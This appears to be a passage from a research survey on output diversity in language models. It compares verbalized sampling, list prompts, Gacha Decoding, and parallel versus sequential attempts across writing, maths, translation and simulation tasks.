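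This requires strings that differ from call to call. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters. They also asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for random strings from a 95-character alphabet. All six clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29. These biases differ between models, and *FLIPS* (2026) identifies models by their departures from randomness.

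Guo and colleagues therefore have the model write two strings of 16 characters and compare them position by position. If the character in the first string has the higher code, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0. When both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however lopsided that distribution is. Only ties cause a bias:

P(1) = (1 − P(tie))/2

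With a 4% chance of a tie, P(1) is 48%. The 16 results form a binary number, which the model rescales to between 0 and 1 and converts into a draw. Across five models and five distributions, this method came closer to the target than using a single string or asking directly in 24 of the 25 combinations. The formula assumes that the two strings are independent, but the model writes both in one response, so the second can depend on the first, as items in a list do. To weaken this dependence, Guo and colleagues have the model shuffle the characters of each string before comparing them.

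## Stories, jokes and ideas: what lists and stated probabilities add

A request for a story or a joke has no correct distribution of answers, so researchers who test creative writing measure how much the texts vary and how good they are. Here too, texts listed in one response vary more than texts from separate calls. Zhang and colleagues argue that the texts vary even more with verbalized sampling, a method they published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, in which the model also states a probability for each item.

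### How verbalized sampling works

The prompt asks for k responses to the user's request, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1 "relative to the full distribution". The model replies in JSON. In the writing experiments, k was 5, and six calls per request produced N = 30 texts.

In one example, the model wrote five jokes about coffee and gave them probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, so taken at face value, they leave more than half of the distribution to jokes the model did not write. The user can keep all five jokes or draw one at random according to the stated probabilities.

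The prompt can also require every response to have a probability below some threshold. Lower thresholds generally gave more varied poems, stories and jokes. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a European country, GPT-4.1 covered the most answers at a threshold of about 0.1, and stricter thresholds made more of its answers wrong. At thresholds below 0.01, the models often returned nothing. A threshold increases diversity but reduces fidelity. If 70% of a population holds some view, an accurate description must give it a probability of 0.7, which a threshold of 0.1 rules out.

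Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants. In one, the model reasons before it writes the set. In the other, the user asks for more sets in the same conversation, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier ones.

### Why the form of the request might matter

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a proof about a completely collapsed model, which always gives its single most probable response to a prompt. The user asks for one answer, a list or a distribution, and ends up with one answer y. The probability P(y) depends on the form of the request:

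- One answer: P(y) = 1 for the base model's most probable answer, and 0 for all others.
- A list of k different answers, from which the user picks one at random: P(y) = 1/k for each answer on the list.
- A distribution, from which the user draws according to the stated probabilities: P(yᵢ) = pᵢ.

In the four-joke example, the base model gives the jokes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The collapsed model always tells the first joke when asked for one. Asking it for a list of all four gives each joke a 25% share, and asking for the jokes with their probabilities can recover the original 40/30/20/10 split. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, each joke's share is too.

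The proof shows that the probabilities a model states can match the base model's, but not that they will. It sets the two equal and assumes that the set contains every possible answer. A model can list all fifty US states, but five jokes are a tiny sample of the possible jokes.

The limit on lists also assumes that all the items differ. If items can repeat, a list can convey unequal probabilities without stating them, as when a list of ten coin flips with seven heads gives heads a probability of 0.7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o on four simple distributions, two of them skewed. With lists of 20 draws, the total variation distance from the target was at most 0.08. With "lists" of a single draw, it was between 0.30 and 0.60, as bad as with ordinary separate calls. So wording the request as a list did not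 help unless the model could give several items.

Complete collapse, in which all six calls return the same five texts, is also an exaggeration. Even then, mean pairwise distance, the score used in the writing experiments, would be 83% of what 30 equally dissimilar texts would get, because only 75 of the 435 pairs would be identical. A high score for 30 pooled texts may therefore reflect variety within each list more than differences between lists.

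The writing experiments do not test the part of the proof that favours stated probabilities. The score weights all 30 texts equally, whatever their probabilities, and a set of five equally weighted texts counts as a list in the proof. If verbalized sampling still beats lists, something other than drawing by probability must explain it. Perhaps mentioning a full distribution leads the model to less typical ideas.

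### Separating the list from the probabilities

The experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. The poem and story prompts gave an opening to continue, and the joke prompts named a topic. Separate calls could be very repetitive. When asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

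The table gives averages over nine or ten models. Diversity is mean pairwise distance as a percentage. The quality scores come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Single requests | Lists | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems: human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
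| Stories: diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

For poems, lists added 6.9 points of diversity to single requests, and verbalized sampling added another 3.6. Listing thus accounts for 66% of the total gain. The share is 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. (For jokes, the paper's separate results for ten models average 57.5 for lists instead of 58.8, which would lower the share to 85%.)

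The effect of stating probabilities varied widely between models. On poems, it added 8.6 points for DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 did slightly better with plain lists. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from lists but gained 4.6 points from verbalized sampling.

Even these differences may not come from the probabilities, because the list prompt specified a Python list and the other prompt specified JSON. Parikh's one-word tests showed that requesting JSON can by itself change a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of describing the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is). None was clearly best overall, so the number's exact meaning seems to matter little. Asking for an unrelated number, such as a word count, would show whether the meaning matters at all.

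*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared lists with and without weights more directly, though for a different task. Two OpenAI models gave five candidate estimates, with or without weights, of how likely a statement was given some new information. The candidates were about half as spread out without weights. This supports the idea that weights can widen the range of candidates a model gives, at least for numerical estimates.

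### Human ratings, quality and model size

People agreed with the automatic score about jokes, where listing brought nearly all of the improvement. For stories, however, they rated texts from lists almost exactly as similar to each other as texts from separate calls. The raters saw stories by DeepSeek-R1, whose automatic diversity score in the main experiment rose from 24.8 to 41.8 with lists. The disagreement may arise because the raters were told to compare plots, while an embedding can also reflect changes in setting or style. Each human average covers only 30 pairs of texts by one model, and a single person rated most of the pairs.

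Quality fell slightly, mostly because of listing. Story quality dropped by 2.4 points with lists and by another 0.4 with stated probabilities. Asking for more texts per call, up to 20, made poems more diverse but lowered their quality. For poems, the variant with reasoning beat single requests on both diversity (25.8) and quality (64.7), but for stories its quality was still lower than with single requests.

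Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain more from the method. On poems, diversity rose by an average of 9.6 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the Gemini models account for all of this difference, since GPT-4.1 gained only 4.6 points and GPT-4.1-mini gained 6.4. On stories and jokes, the smaller model of each pair gained slightly more than the larger one. The claim has better support for the variant with reasoning, because both larger models gained more on poems than their smaller versions did.

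By contrast, Springer and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models write less varied stories. The trend persisted when the models thought of ideas first. When the models wrote several stories in one context, it persisted in Qwen2.5, but in Llama diversity stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

### Questions with many answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, collecting 100 answers per method, 20 per call. Separate calls produced 10% of the correct answers on average, lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%, so listing alone achieved 95% of verbalized sampling's gain in coverage over separate calls. About 4% of the answers from lists and from verbalized sampling were wrong, compared with almost none from separate calls.

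Results were similar for simulated die rolls. The KL divergence from equal frequencies averaged 0.93 for single requests, 0.06 for lists and 0.03 for verbalized sampling.

Varied outputs were also somewhat useful as training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems with every method, and the researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems from single requests, but rose to 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. On factual questions, the answer the model rated most probable was right about as often as a single answer (33% versus 31%). The refusal rate for harmful requests stayed above 97%.

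### Text frequencies and real donations

The strongest evidence for the probabilities themselves comes from a test on US state names. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated distribution matched the names' frequencies in web text with a KL divergence of 0.12, and GPT-4.1's was almost as close, at 0.13. Both were much closer than a list of all the states. The model had to give every possible answer, so the proof's assumption of a complete set held.

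The match does not show that the model reproduced its base distribution. Zhang and colleagues did not sample a base model's answers to "Name a US state", and how often a name occurs on the web may differ from how often it follows that question. They also averaged the stated probabilities over ten calls, which tends to improve the match, so the probabilities from a single call will probably match somewhat less well.

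The reference contains no human opinions either. New York ranks first in it because people often write the words "New York", which is a poor measure of how many would name it as their favourite state. A low divergence here is therefore weak evidence that a model could describe the results of an opinion survey.

Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations about donating to charity, using real human behaviour as the reference. In the original experiment, one participant tried to persuade another to give part of a two-dollar payment to Save the Children. In the simulation, GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the models being tested played the person being persuaded, with a persona that matched a real participant. At each turn, the model being persuaded wrote several possible replies, and the software picked one to continue the conversation.

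They compared donations in 200 conversations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The averages over nine models were:

| Method | Distance from real donations |
|---|---|
| Single replies | 0.390 |
| Lists | 0.287 |
| Verbalized sampling, five replies, weighted choice | 0.246 |
| Verbalized sampling, model decides how many, equal chances | 0.198 |
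| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the original conversations | 0.119 |

DeepSeek-R1 slightly surpassed the fine-tuned model, at 0.114. But for all nine models, the version that ignored the stated probabilities matched people better than the version that sampled replies according to them. The two versions also differed in the number of replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, but it doesn't support the idea that the probabilities themselves produce the realism.

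The simulation also became much more accurate for the group as a whole than for individuals. The average difference between a simulated donation and the matching participant's donation fell only from 0.649 with single replies to 0.625 with the best version. Such a model may approximate how donations are distributed without predicting how much each person gives.

### Later tests favour plain lists

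Independent researchers have confirmed that asking for several answers at once increases diversity, but not that asking for probabilities increases it further. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because a plain request for all answers did as well or better. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct answers with a plain list and 87% when the same kind of prompt asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively. Putting the plain-list instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, had a larger effect on GPT-4o, reducing its coverage to 76%.

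Geng and colleagues ran a larger comparison on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Their tasks were open-ended chat, fiction and prompts for image generators, with up to 512 responses per prompt. To stop poor responses from inflating diversity, they counted only those whose quality was above 95% of the average for single requests. Plain lists often did better than every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling.

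They suggest that their lists did well because they tuned the number of items per list and collected many more responses than earlier studies. The wording may also have helped, since their list prompt asked for distinct and varied responses, while Zhang and colleagues' asked only for a number of responses. Users who want variety would naturally ask for it, so the newer comparison is the more useful guide for practice.

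Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, moves the random choice outside the model:

1. The model names a series of decisions that will shape the response, such as a story's setting, main character and point of view.
2. For the first decision it lists several options, and an external random number generator picks one with equal chances.
3. It lists options for the next decision in light of the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
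4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

Five options for each of six decisions give 15,625 possible combinations. The model generates each short set of options jointly, but separate runs of the whole procedure stay independent and differ because the random picks differ. This addresses the weakness of ordinary lists, which can come out nearly the same for every user.

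On chat prompts with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 responses from Gacha Decoding had 7.1 times the diversity of single requests. About 55 Gacha Decoding responses had as much variety as 256 from lists, and about 12 had as much as 256 from verbalized sampling. Putting a random string in the prompt worked well for coin flips but was even less effective here, since about 7 Gacha Decoding responses matched 256 produced that way. A random string can settle a choice between two options, but it doesn't supply ideas for a different story. Gacha Decoding uses more tokens per response because the model has to list options several times before it writes anything.

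### Which differences are worth having

Variety is not always an improvement. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* sorts requests into eight categories according to what should differ between two answers:

| Type of request | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One verifiable answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several verifiable answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The correct answer given |
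| Random choice | A roll of a die | The option chosen |
| Problem with a verifiable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The strategy |
| Problem or design with partly verifiable solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, genre, tone and similar elements |
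| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

A general request for variety can lead to wrong answers in the first category. If a model has correctly named the largest Spanish-speaking country, any different answer is wrong. The researchers therefore had the model classify the request first and then put the matching criterion into the prompt, both for lists and for follow-up turns, which they call in-context regeneration. In the follow-up to a maths problem, they asked for another strategy and mentioned that only one result is correct. For a story, they asked for changes in elements such as genre or point of view. Both forms increased meaningful differences where variety was welcome and kept answers consistent elsewhere. The approach depends on correct classification, since a model that mistakes a historical question for creative writing could invent facts.

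The researchers also applied the method to the prompt for a metaphor about time, which most models answer with a river. Compared with answers from separate calls, the method's answers covered 1.6 times as much area on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 times as much for GPT-4o and 3.5 times as much for Claude 4 Sonnet. The outermost points determine this area, so a few unusual metaphors could account for much of the increase.

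To check the categories, 22 people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half had no further guidance, and the others saw the criterion for the category. The two groups' majority judgments correlated at 0.90, so the criteria mostly match what people already regard as a real difference. Language-model judges given the criterion correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the unguided group, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. With only 15 pairs per category, the results for single categories are rough. The study left out maths problems because the annotators lacked the training to compare strategies.

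The same researchers argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both the same way for every task. That can explain part of the trade-off, for instance where a general score counts a wrong fact as welcome variety. But Zhang and colleagues judged poems and stories by criteria for creative writing and still saw quality fall as lists got longer, so measurement does not explain all of it.

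### When a model sees earlier ideas

A model writing a list can see its earlier answers, but it has to write them one after another. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) tested whether parallel calls can produce equally varied ideas without showing the model any earlier ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote very short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Each method produced 150 ideas for each of 12 prompts.

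The simplest change added one sentence telling the model to make its response stand out from others that might exist for the same task. The calls remained fully independent. Mean pairwise distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06, automatic quality scores also rose, and the calls used only about 10% more tokens. Models can therefore avoid some of their usual answers even when those answers are not in the prompt.

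Planning worked much better. The model proposed five broad directions in a single call, and 30 parallel calls then followed each direction. Because the model lists the directions together, this method generates themes jointly and everything else independently. Planning and the extra sentence together raised the distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini.

The remaining methods had two rounds. Each call in the second round was given ideas from the first and had to write something different. When a call was given its own earlier idea and one or two others, the best results were about as good as planning for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but lower for Claude, at 0.21. Providing specific ideas was particularly good at preventing near-duplicates, but it used more tokens. For GPT-5.4, the version with two other ideas used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain independent calls, compared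 with 1.6 times for planning.

Earlier answers in the context help most when they differ from call to call. Ibrahim and colleagues grouped all ideas for a prompt into themes and counted how many ideas each method needed to match the spread of 150 ordinary independent ones. With the extra sentence, calls given different earlier ideas needed about 7, and so did planning. Independent calls needed 18, and calls that were all given the same three representative ideas needed 24. A likely reason is that calls given the same examples avoid them in the same way and produce the same next most obvious idea.

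The experiment had no condition with plain lists or verbalized sampling, so it does not show how planning compares with them. Its quality scores are automatic, and for slogans they mainly measure how rarely a phrase repeats. The results held when the researchers replaced that score with a language-model judge.

### Can prompting restore what post-training removed?

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at different stages of post-training for Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for single requests.

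This seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but they tested only separate answers, with and without written reasoning. They found that single requests keep returning similar answers. The Tulu results show that a different request can still draw varied answers from the same weights, so a model that strongly favours one poem when asked for one can still be able to write five different ones.

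The 66.8% figure is based on mean pairwise distance, which measures the amount of variety. It is not the share of the base model's ideas that were recovered, because two sets of poems could have the same score without sharing any ideas.

A third of the measured diversity was still missing. Similarly, Springer and colleagues' instruction-tuned models remained less diverse than the base models even with several stories in one context. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of the original pretrained layers in post-trained models. In each of three model families, this raised diversity on questions with many correct answers, even when the models with and without the restored layers all used verbalized sampling. The prompt alone had therefore failed to elicit some answers.

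These findings support a narrower version of Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion: prompting can recover much of the lost variety, but the methods tested so far do not recover all of it. Testing list prompts and verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would show how much of the loss at each training stage these methods can reverse.

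## Solving problems: separate attempts and attempts that see each other

A program can often check the answer to a maths problem or a programming task, but it can't do this for a story. When a checker is available, several attempts are useful even if most are wrong, provided that one is right and the checker finds it. Without a checker, one can still collect several answers and keep the most common one. More variety among the attempts tends to help when there is a checker, but can do harm when the most common answer is kept.

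### At least one right answer, or the most common one

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a given problem with probability p in each separate call, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer, even if its share is below half.

Separate calls are independent on any one problem, but their errors are correlated over a whole test, because some problems are harder than others. If an attempt fails, the problem is probably hard, and the next attempt will probably fail too. The table compares three made-up tests on which a single attempt is right 60% of the time. In all three, every wrong attempt at a problem gives the same wrong answer.

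| How often an attempt succeeds | Correlation between attempts | Pass@9 | Majority vote of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every problem | 0 | 99.97% | 73% |
| 100% on half the problems, 20% on the others | 0.67 | 93% | 51% |
| 100% on 60% of the problems, 0% on the others | 1 | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, voting is worse than a single attempt because a common wrong answer wins the vote on the hard problems, where a single attempt is occasionally right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most problems of a difficult science benchmark.

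*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N votes with an average correlation of ρ:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This equals the variance for N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, as Nitarach (2026) calculates in *Model Capability Dominates*. Adding more votes cannot raise that number above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

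Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. (With 15 models answering, lucky guesses probably account for part of that last figure.)

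### School maths problems solved in different ways

Troshin and colleagues compared separate calls, a list prompt and iterative sampling on GSM8K. To measure how much the methods of solution varied, they had another model reduce each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and calculated the share of distinct steps in each set. The table shows results for three of the five Qwen3 models they tested.

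| Model and method | Usable solutions | Different steps | Average accuracy | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, separate calls | 4.2 | 34.7% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, list | 2.8 | 64.1% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, iterative | 4.9 | 79.8% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B, separate calls | 4.9 | 31.5% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, list | 3.6 | 57.1% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B, iterative | 5.0 | 59.3% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
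| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, separate calls | 4.7 | 30.7% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, list | 2.3 | 64.5% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, iterative | 4.2 | 62.0% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With Qwen3-8B, iterative sampling more than doubled the share of different steps without lowering accuracy. But it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.73, and the list caused a similar drop for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the loss in quality to answers that their software failed to extract.

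The unequal numbers of solutions also distort the comparison. If five solutions are identical, 20% of their steps count as different, but if two are identical, 50% do, so short lists look more varied than they are. Multiplying the share of different steps by the number of solutions roughly corrects for this. Qwen3-8B's separate calls then contain about 1.5 solutions' worth of different steps, its lists 1.8 and its iterative sets 3.9. The correction removes most of the list's advantage but not the iterative method's.

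The greater variety did not produce more right answers. For all five models, separate calls were the most likely to include at least one correct solution, although their steps were usually the least varied. Lists had fewer attempts, which partly explains this. The models also already solved about 90% of the problems, and a different method that reaches the same answer doesn't improve accuracy. Since GSM8K was the only dataset, the experiment can't show whether varied methods would help on problems that the models usually get wrong.

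### Why reasoning models did better with separate attempts

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, including AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition questions with whole-number answers. In one condition, models such as Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question in separate calls, and a majority vote decided the final answer. In the other, they answered eight times in sequence, usually after the prompt "Please re-answer", and only the last answer counted. The context for each new attempt contained either all earlier solutions or only the latest.

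Separate attempts did better than attempts that saw each other, most clearly for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. They also did better on 167 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, where the program that passed the most tests was kept. Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the difference.

The vote does not seem to fully explain the advantage of the separate attempts, even though only they had one. Applying the same vote to the sequences did not improve their results on AIME. On the programming tasks, choosing the best program from each sequence narrowed the gap but did not close it. Even with an ideal selector that always found a correct answer if there was one, the gap remained or grew.

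Context length does not seem to explain why sequential attempts were less accurate. When the prompt included only the latest solution, the input was barely longer than in separate calls, but the models still did worse. Gu and colleagues also put unrelated code in front of the programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of them without this padding and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it.

The remaining explanation is that the models explored less when earlier solutions were in the context. They wrote much less reasoning, and by the eighth attempt Gemini averaged under 2,000 tokens of it. On one AIME question, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used the same faulty argument and reached the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735. Gemini's programs were more alike within sequences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.88 across separate calls. Attention maps of Qwen3-14B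 also showed a copying pattern, in which the model attends to matching passages of its earlier solutions as it writes.

To force more exploration, Gu and colleagues showed the models the errors from the hidden tests after every failed program. Sequences then performed as well as separate attempts for two of three models. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the feedback also showed where the programs failed.

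These results conflict less with those of Troshin and colleagues than they seem to. Troshin and colleagues asked for another solution to add to a set, while "Please re-answer" is a request for a replacement, with no requirement that it differ. A model that still rates its answer as correct can repeat it. Earlier answers in the context therefore do not guarantee variety, and the instruction seems to matter a good deal.

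### Mistakes carried into the next attempt

A wrong solution in the context can make the next one worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems that strong open models solve only some of the time. The models saw each problem either alone or with one or two incorrect drafts, which they were told to verify first. With the drafts, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the AIME 2025 problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, but that of GPT-5 only from 88% to 82%.

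Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, a program can compare the tree structures of solutions. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found more literal copying, with over 75% of the wrong choices repeating a mistake from the context.

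Over many rounds, these effects can trap a model. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) defines an attractor as a set of answers that a sequence rarely leaves once it has entered. Across 27 combinations of model, method and benchmark, 54% of sequences reached an attractor within four rounds. An attractor is harmless if its answers are correct, but at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong in cases where another sequence from the same model had settled on a correct answer.

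Switching at random between three models helped sequences move away from their earlier answers. In almost every comparison, the mixed sequences reached a correct answer at some point on more problems than the same number of separate attempts did. But they also abandoned correct answers more often, so simple mixing did not improve final accuracy. Rance and colleagues gained about two percentage points in final accuracy with a schedule that balanced exploration against keeping correct answers.

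Failed attempts can still be useful. In *ReAPO*, a reinforcement learning method (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a checker tells the model that its answer is wrong and that it should try something else. Even before training, the model needed substantially fewer attempts to reach a given pass@k than with separate calls. These results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the problems were different. Seeing a wrong draft can keep a model from a solution it would often have found, but this risk is smaller on problems where separate calls nearly always fail in the same way.

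### Translating again for a better version

Translation falls between maths and creative writing, because a sentence has many good translations but also clearly wrong ones. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models translate English texts into six languages up to 30 times, either in separate calls or in one conversation with the request "Please translate again for a better version." A scoring model then picked the best translation.

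When Qwen3-32B produced two translations, almost none were exact duplicates with sequential sampling, compared with a reported 90% or so with separate calls. The 90% is surprisingly high for a temperature of 1, and the plot shows the share of new translations, so the text may have mislabeled that figure as duplicates. Sequential sampling has fewer duplicates at this stage either way, but in later rounds it produced repeats more often than separate calls did.

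Wu and colleagues reduced this repetition by keeping only the original translation and the latest one in the conversation. The best of 30 translations then scored 2.56 on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors where lower is better, compared with 2.69 with the full history and 3.01 with separate calls. On COMET, another automatic score, the short history did slightly better than separate calls and the full history slightly worse.

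Human judges found the best of 30 sequential translations more fluent and better in style than the best of 30 separate ones, but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation grows. The lower accuracy is a risk for users who can't read the original, since a fluent mistranslation is hard to notice.

Part of the benefit comes from being able to revise a complete draft, which helps even if no one needs several versions. When a model translates two consecutive sentences, it writes the first before it has translated the second. In the experiment, translations of the same sentence were worse when it came first in the pair than when it came second, and a second round removed most of this difference.

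### Correct solutions that rarely appear

Many problems have several correct solutions, and standard tests give full marks to a model that always finds the same one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The tasks include colouring a graph, writing Python code and planning meals from a pantry.

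One can calculate the expected number of different correct solutions in a set of separate calls as in the US states example, counting only correct answers. This number rises with accuracy as well as variety. A model that is always right but gives one solution 95% of the time and another 5% produces an average of 1.34 different correct solutions in eight calls. A model that is right only 10% of the time, evenly across four solutions, produces an average of 0.73. The benchmark therefore also reports the chance that two correct answers are different solutions, which is 0.095 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

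Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered this chance for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 combinations of task and algorithm, much as Olmo 3's correct answers became less varied. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before this training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

Large commercial models also tended to repeat the same few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 calls on the harder graph problems correctly, but eight calls yielded only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. In a separate run with 512 calls per problem, the average was 1.72. On the harder Python tasks, 512 calls found an average of 1.34 of about 355 known solutions. Combining four answers from each of two models always gave more distinct solutions than the average of the two models alone, because different models favour different solutions.

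The narrowing can also reduce the share of problems a model solves. With 32 attempts per problem on the maths benchmark AMC23, a starting model solved 87.5% of the problems at least once. After training with one common algorithm, it solved 76.7%. With this algorithm, the share solved at least once fell on four of six maths benchmarks and rose on two. Training with a different algorithm gave 85.0% on AMC23.

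ModeBench's main results come from separate calls that don't ask for an unusual solution, so they show what models do by default. The wording of the prompt explains part of the concentration. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations from the algebra tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers. Running list prompts on the same tasks would show how many of the missing solutions the models can produce on request.

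### Tokens, context length and waiting time

Eight sequential attempts take about eight times as long as eight parallel calls, and each attempt after the first also has to process the earlier solutions. The second attempt processes one earlier solution, the third processes two, and so on, for a total of 28 over eight attempts. At 1,500 tokens per solution, that adds 42,000 tokens. Keeping only the latest solution reduces this to 10,500.

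Long contexts also require more computation for attention, which grows with the square of the length because the model relates each token to all earlier ones. Eight separate texts of 2,000 tokens require attention over about 16 million pairs of tokens, while one text of 16,000 tokens requires 128 million. The overall difference is smaller because attention is only part of the total computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that parallel strategies can often generate more tokens for the same compute.

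The way budgets are matched can decide which method looks better. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, although the later attempts in a sequence contained less reasoning and so took less computation to generate. Comparisons at equal token counts have favoured sequences. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), repeated refinement by a Qwen3 model beat voting over separate attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports scores of about 0.49 for sequences and 0.45 for separate attempts on competitive programming, each with 160,000 tokens. The best results came from running up to 16 sequences in parallel, each with 16 rounds of checking and refinement.

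*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, seems to support separate attempts. Splitting a fixed token budget across ten separate runs, rather than using it all on one long run, raised the score on all five benchmarks, for example from 0.417 to 0.606 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 0.625 to 0.653 on FrontierMath. But a problem counted as solved if any of the ten runs was right, so users benefit only if they can recognise the right answer. Newer models generally gained less from the split.

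### When a different method changes the final answer

Suppose a model can use two methods, and each always leads to its own answer. Method A is right on 80% of problems and method B on the other 20%, but the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem and uses A in 95% of its attempts on both. With ten separate attempts and a reliable checker, it solves nearly all of the first group and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the second, or 88% overall. If a prompt makes it use both methods equally often, it solves 99.9% overall.

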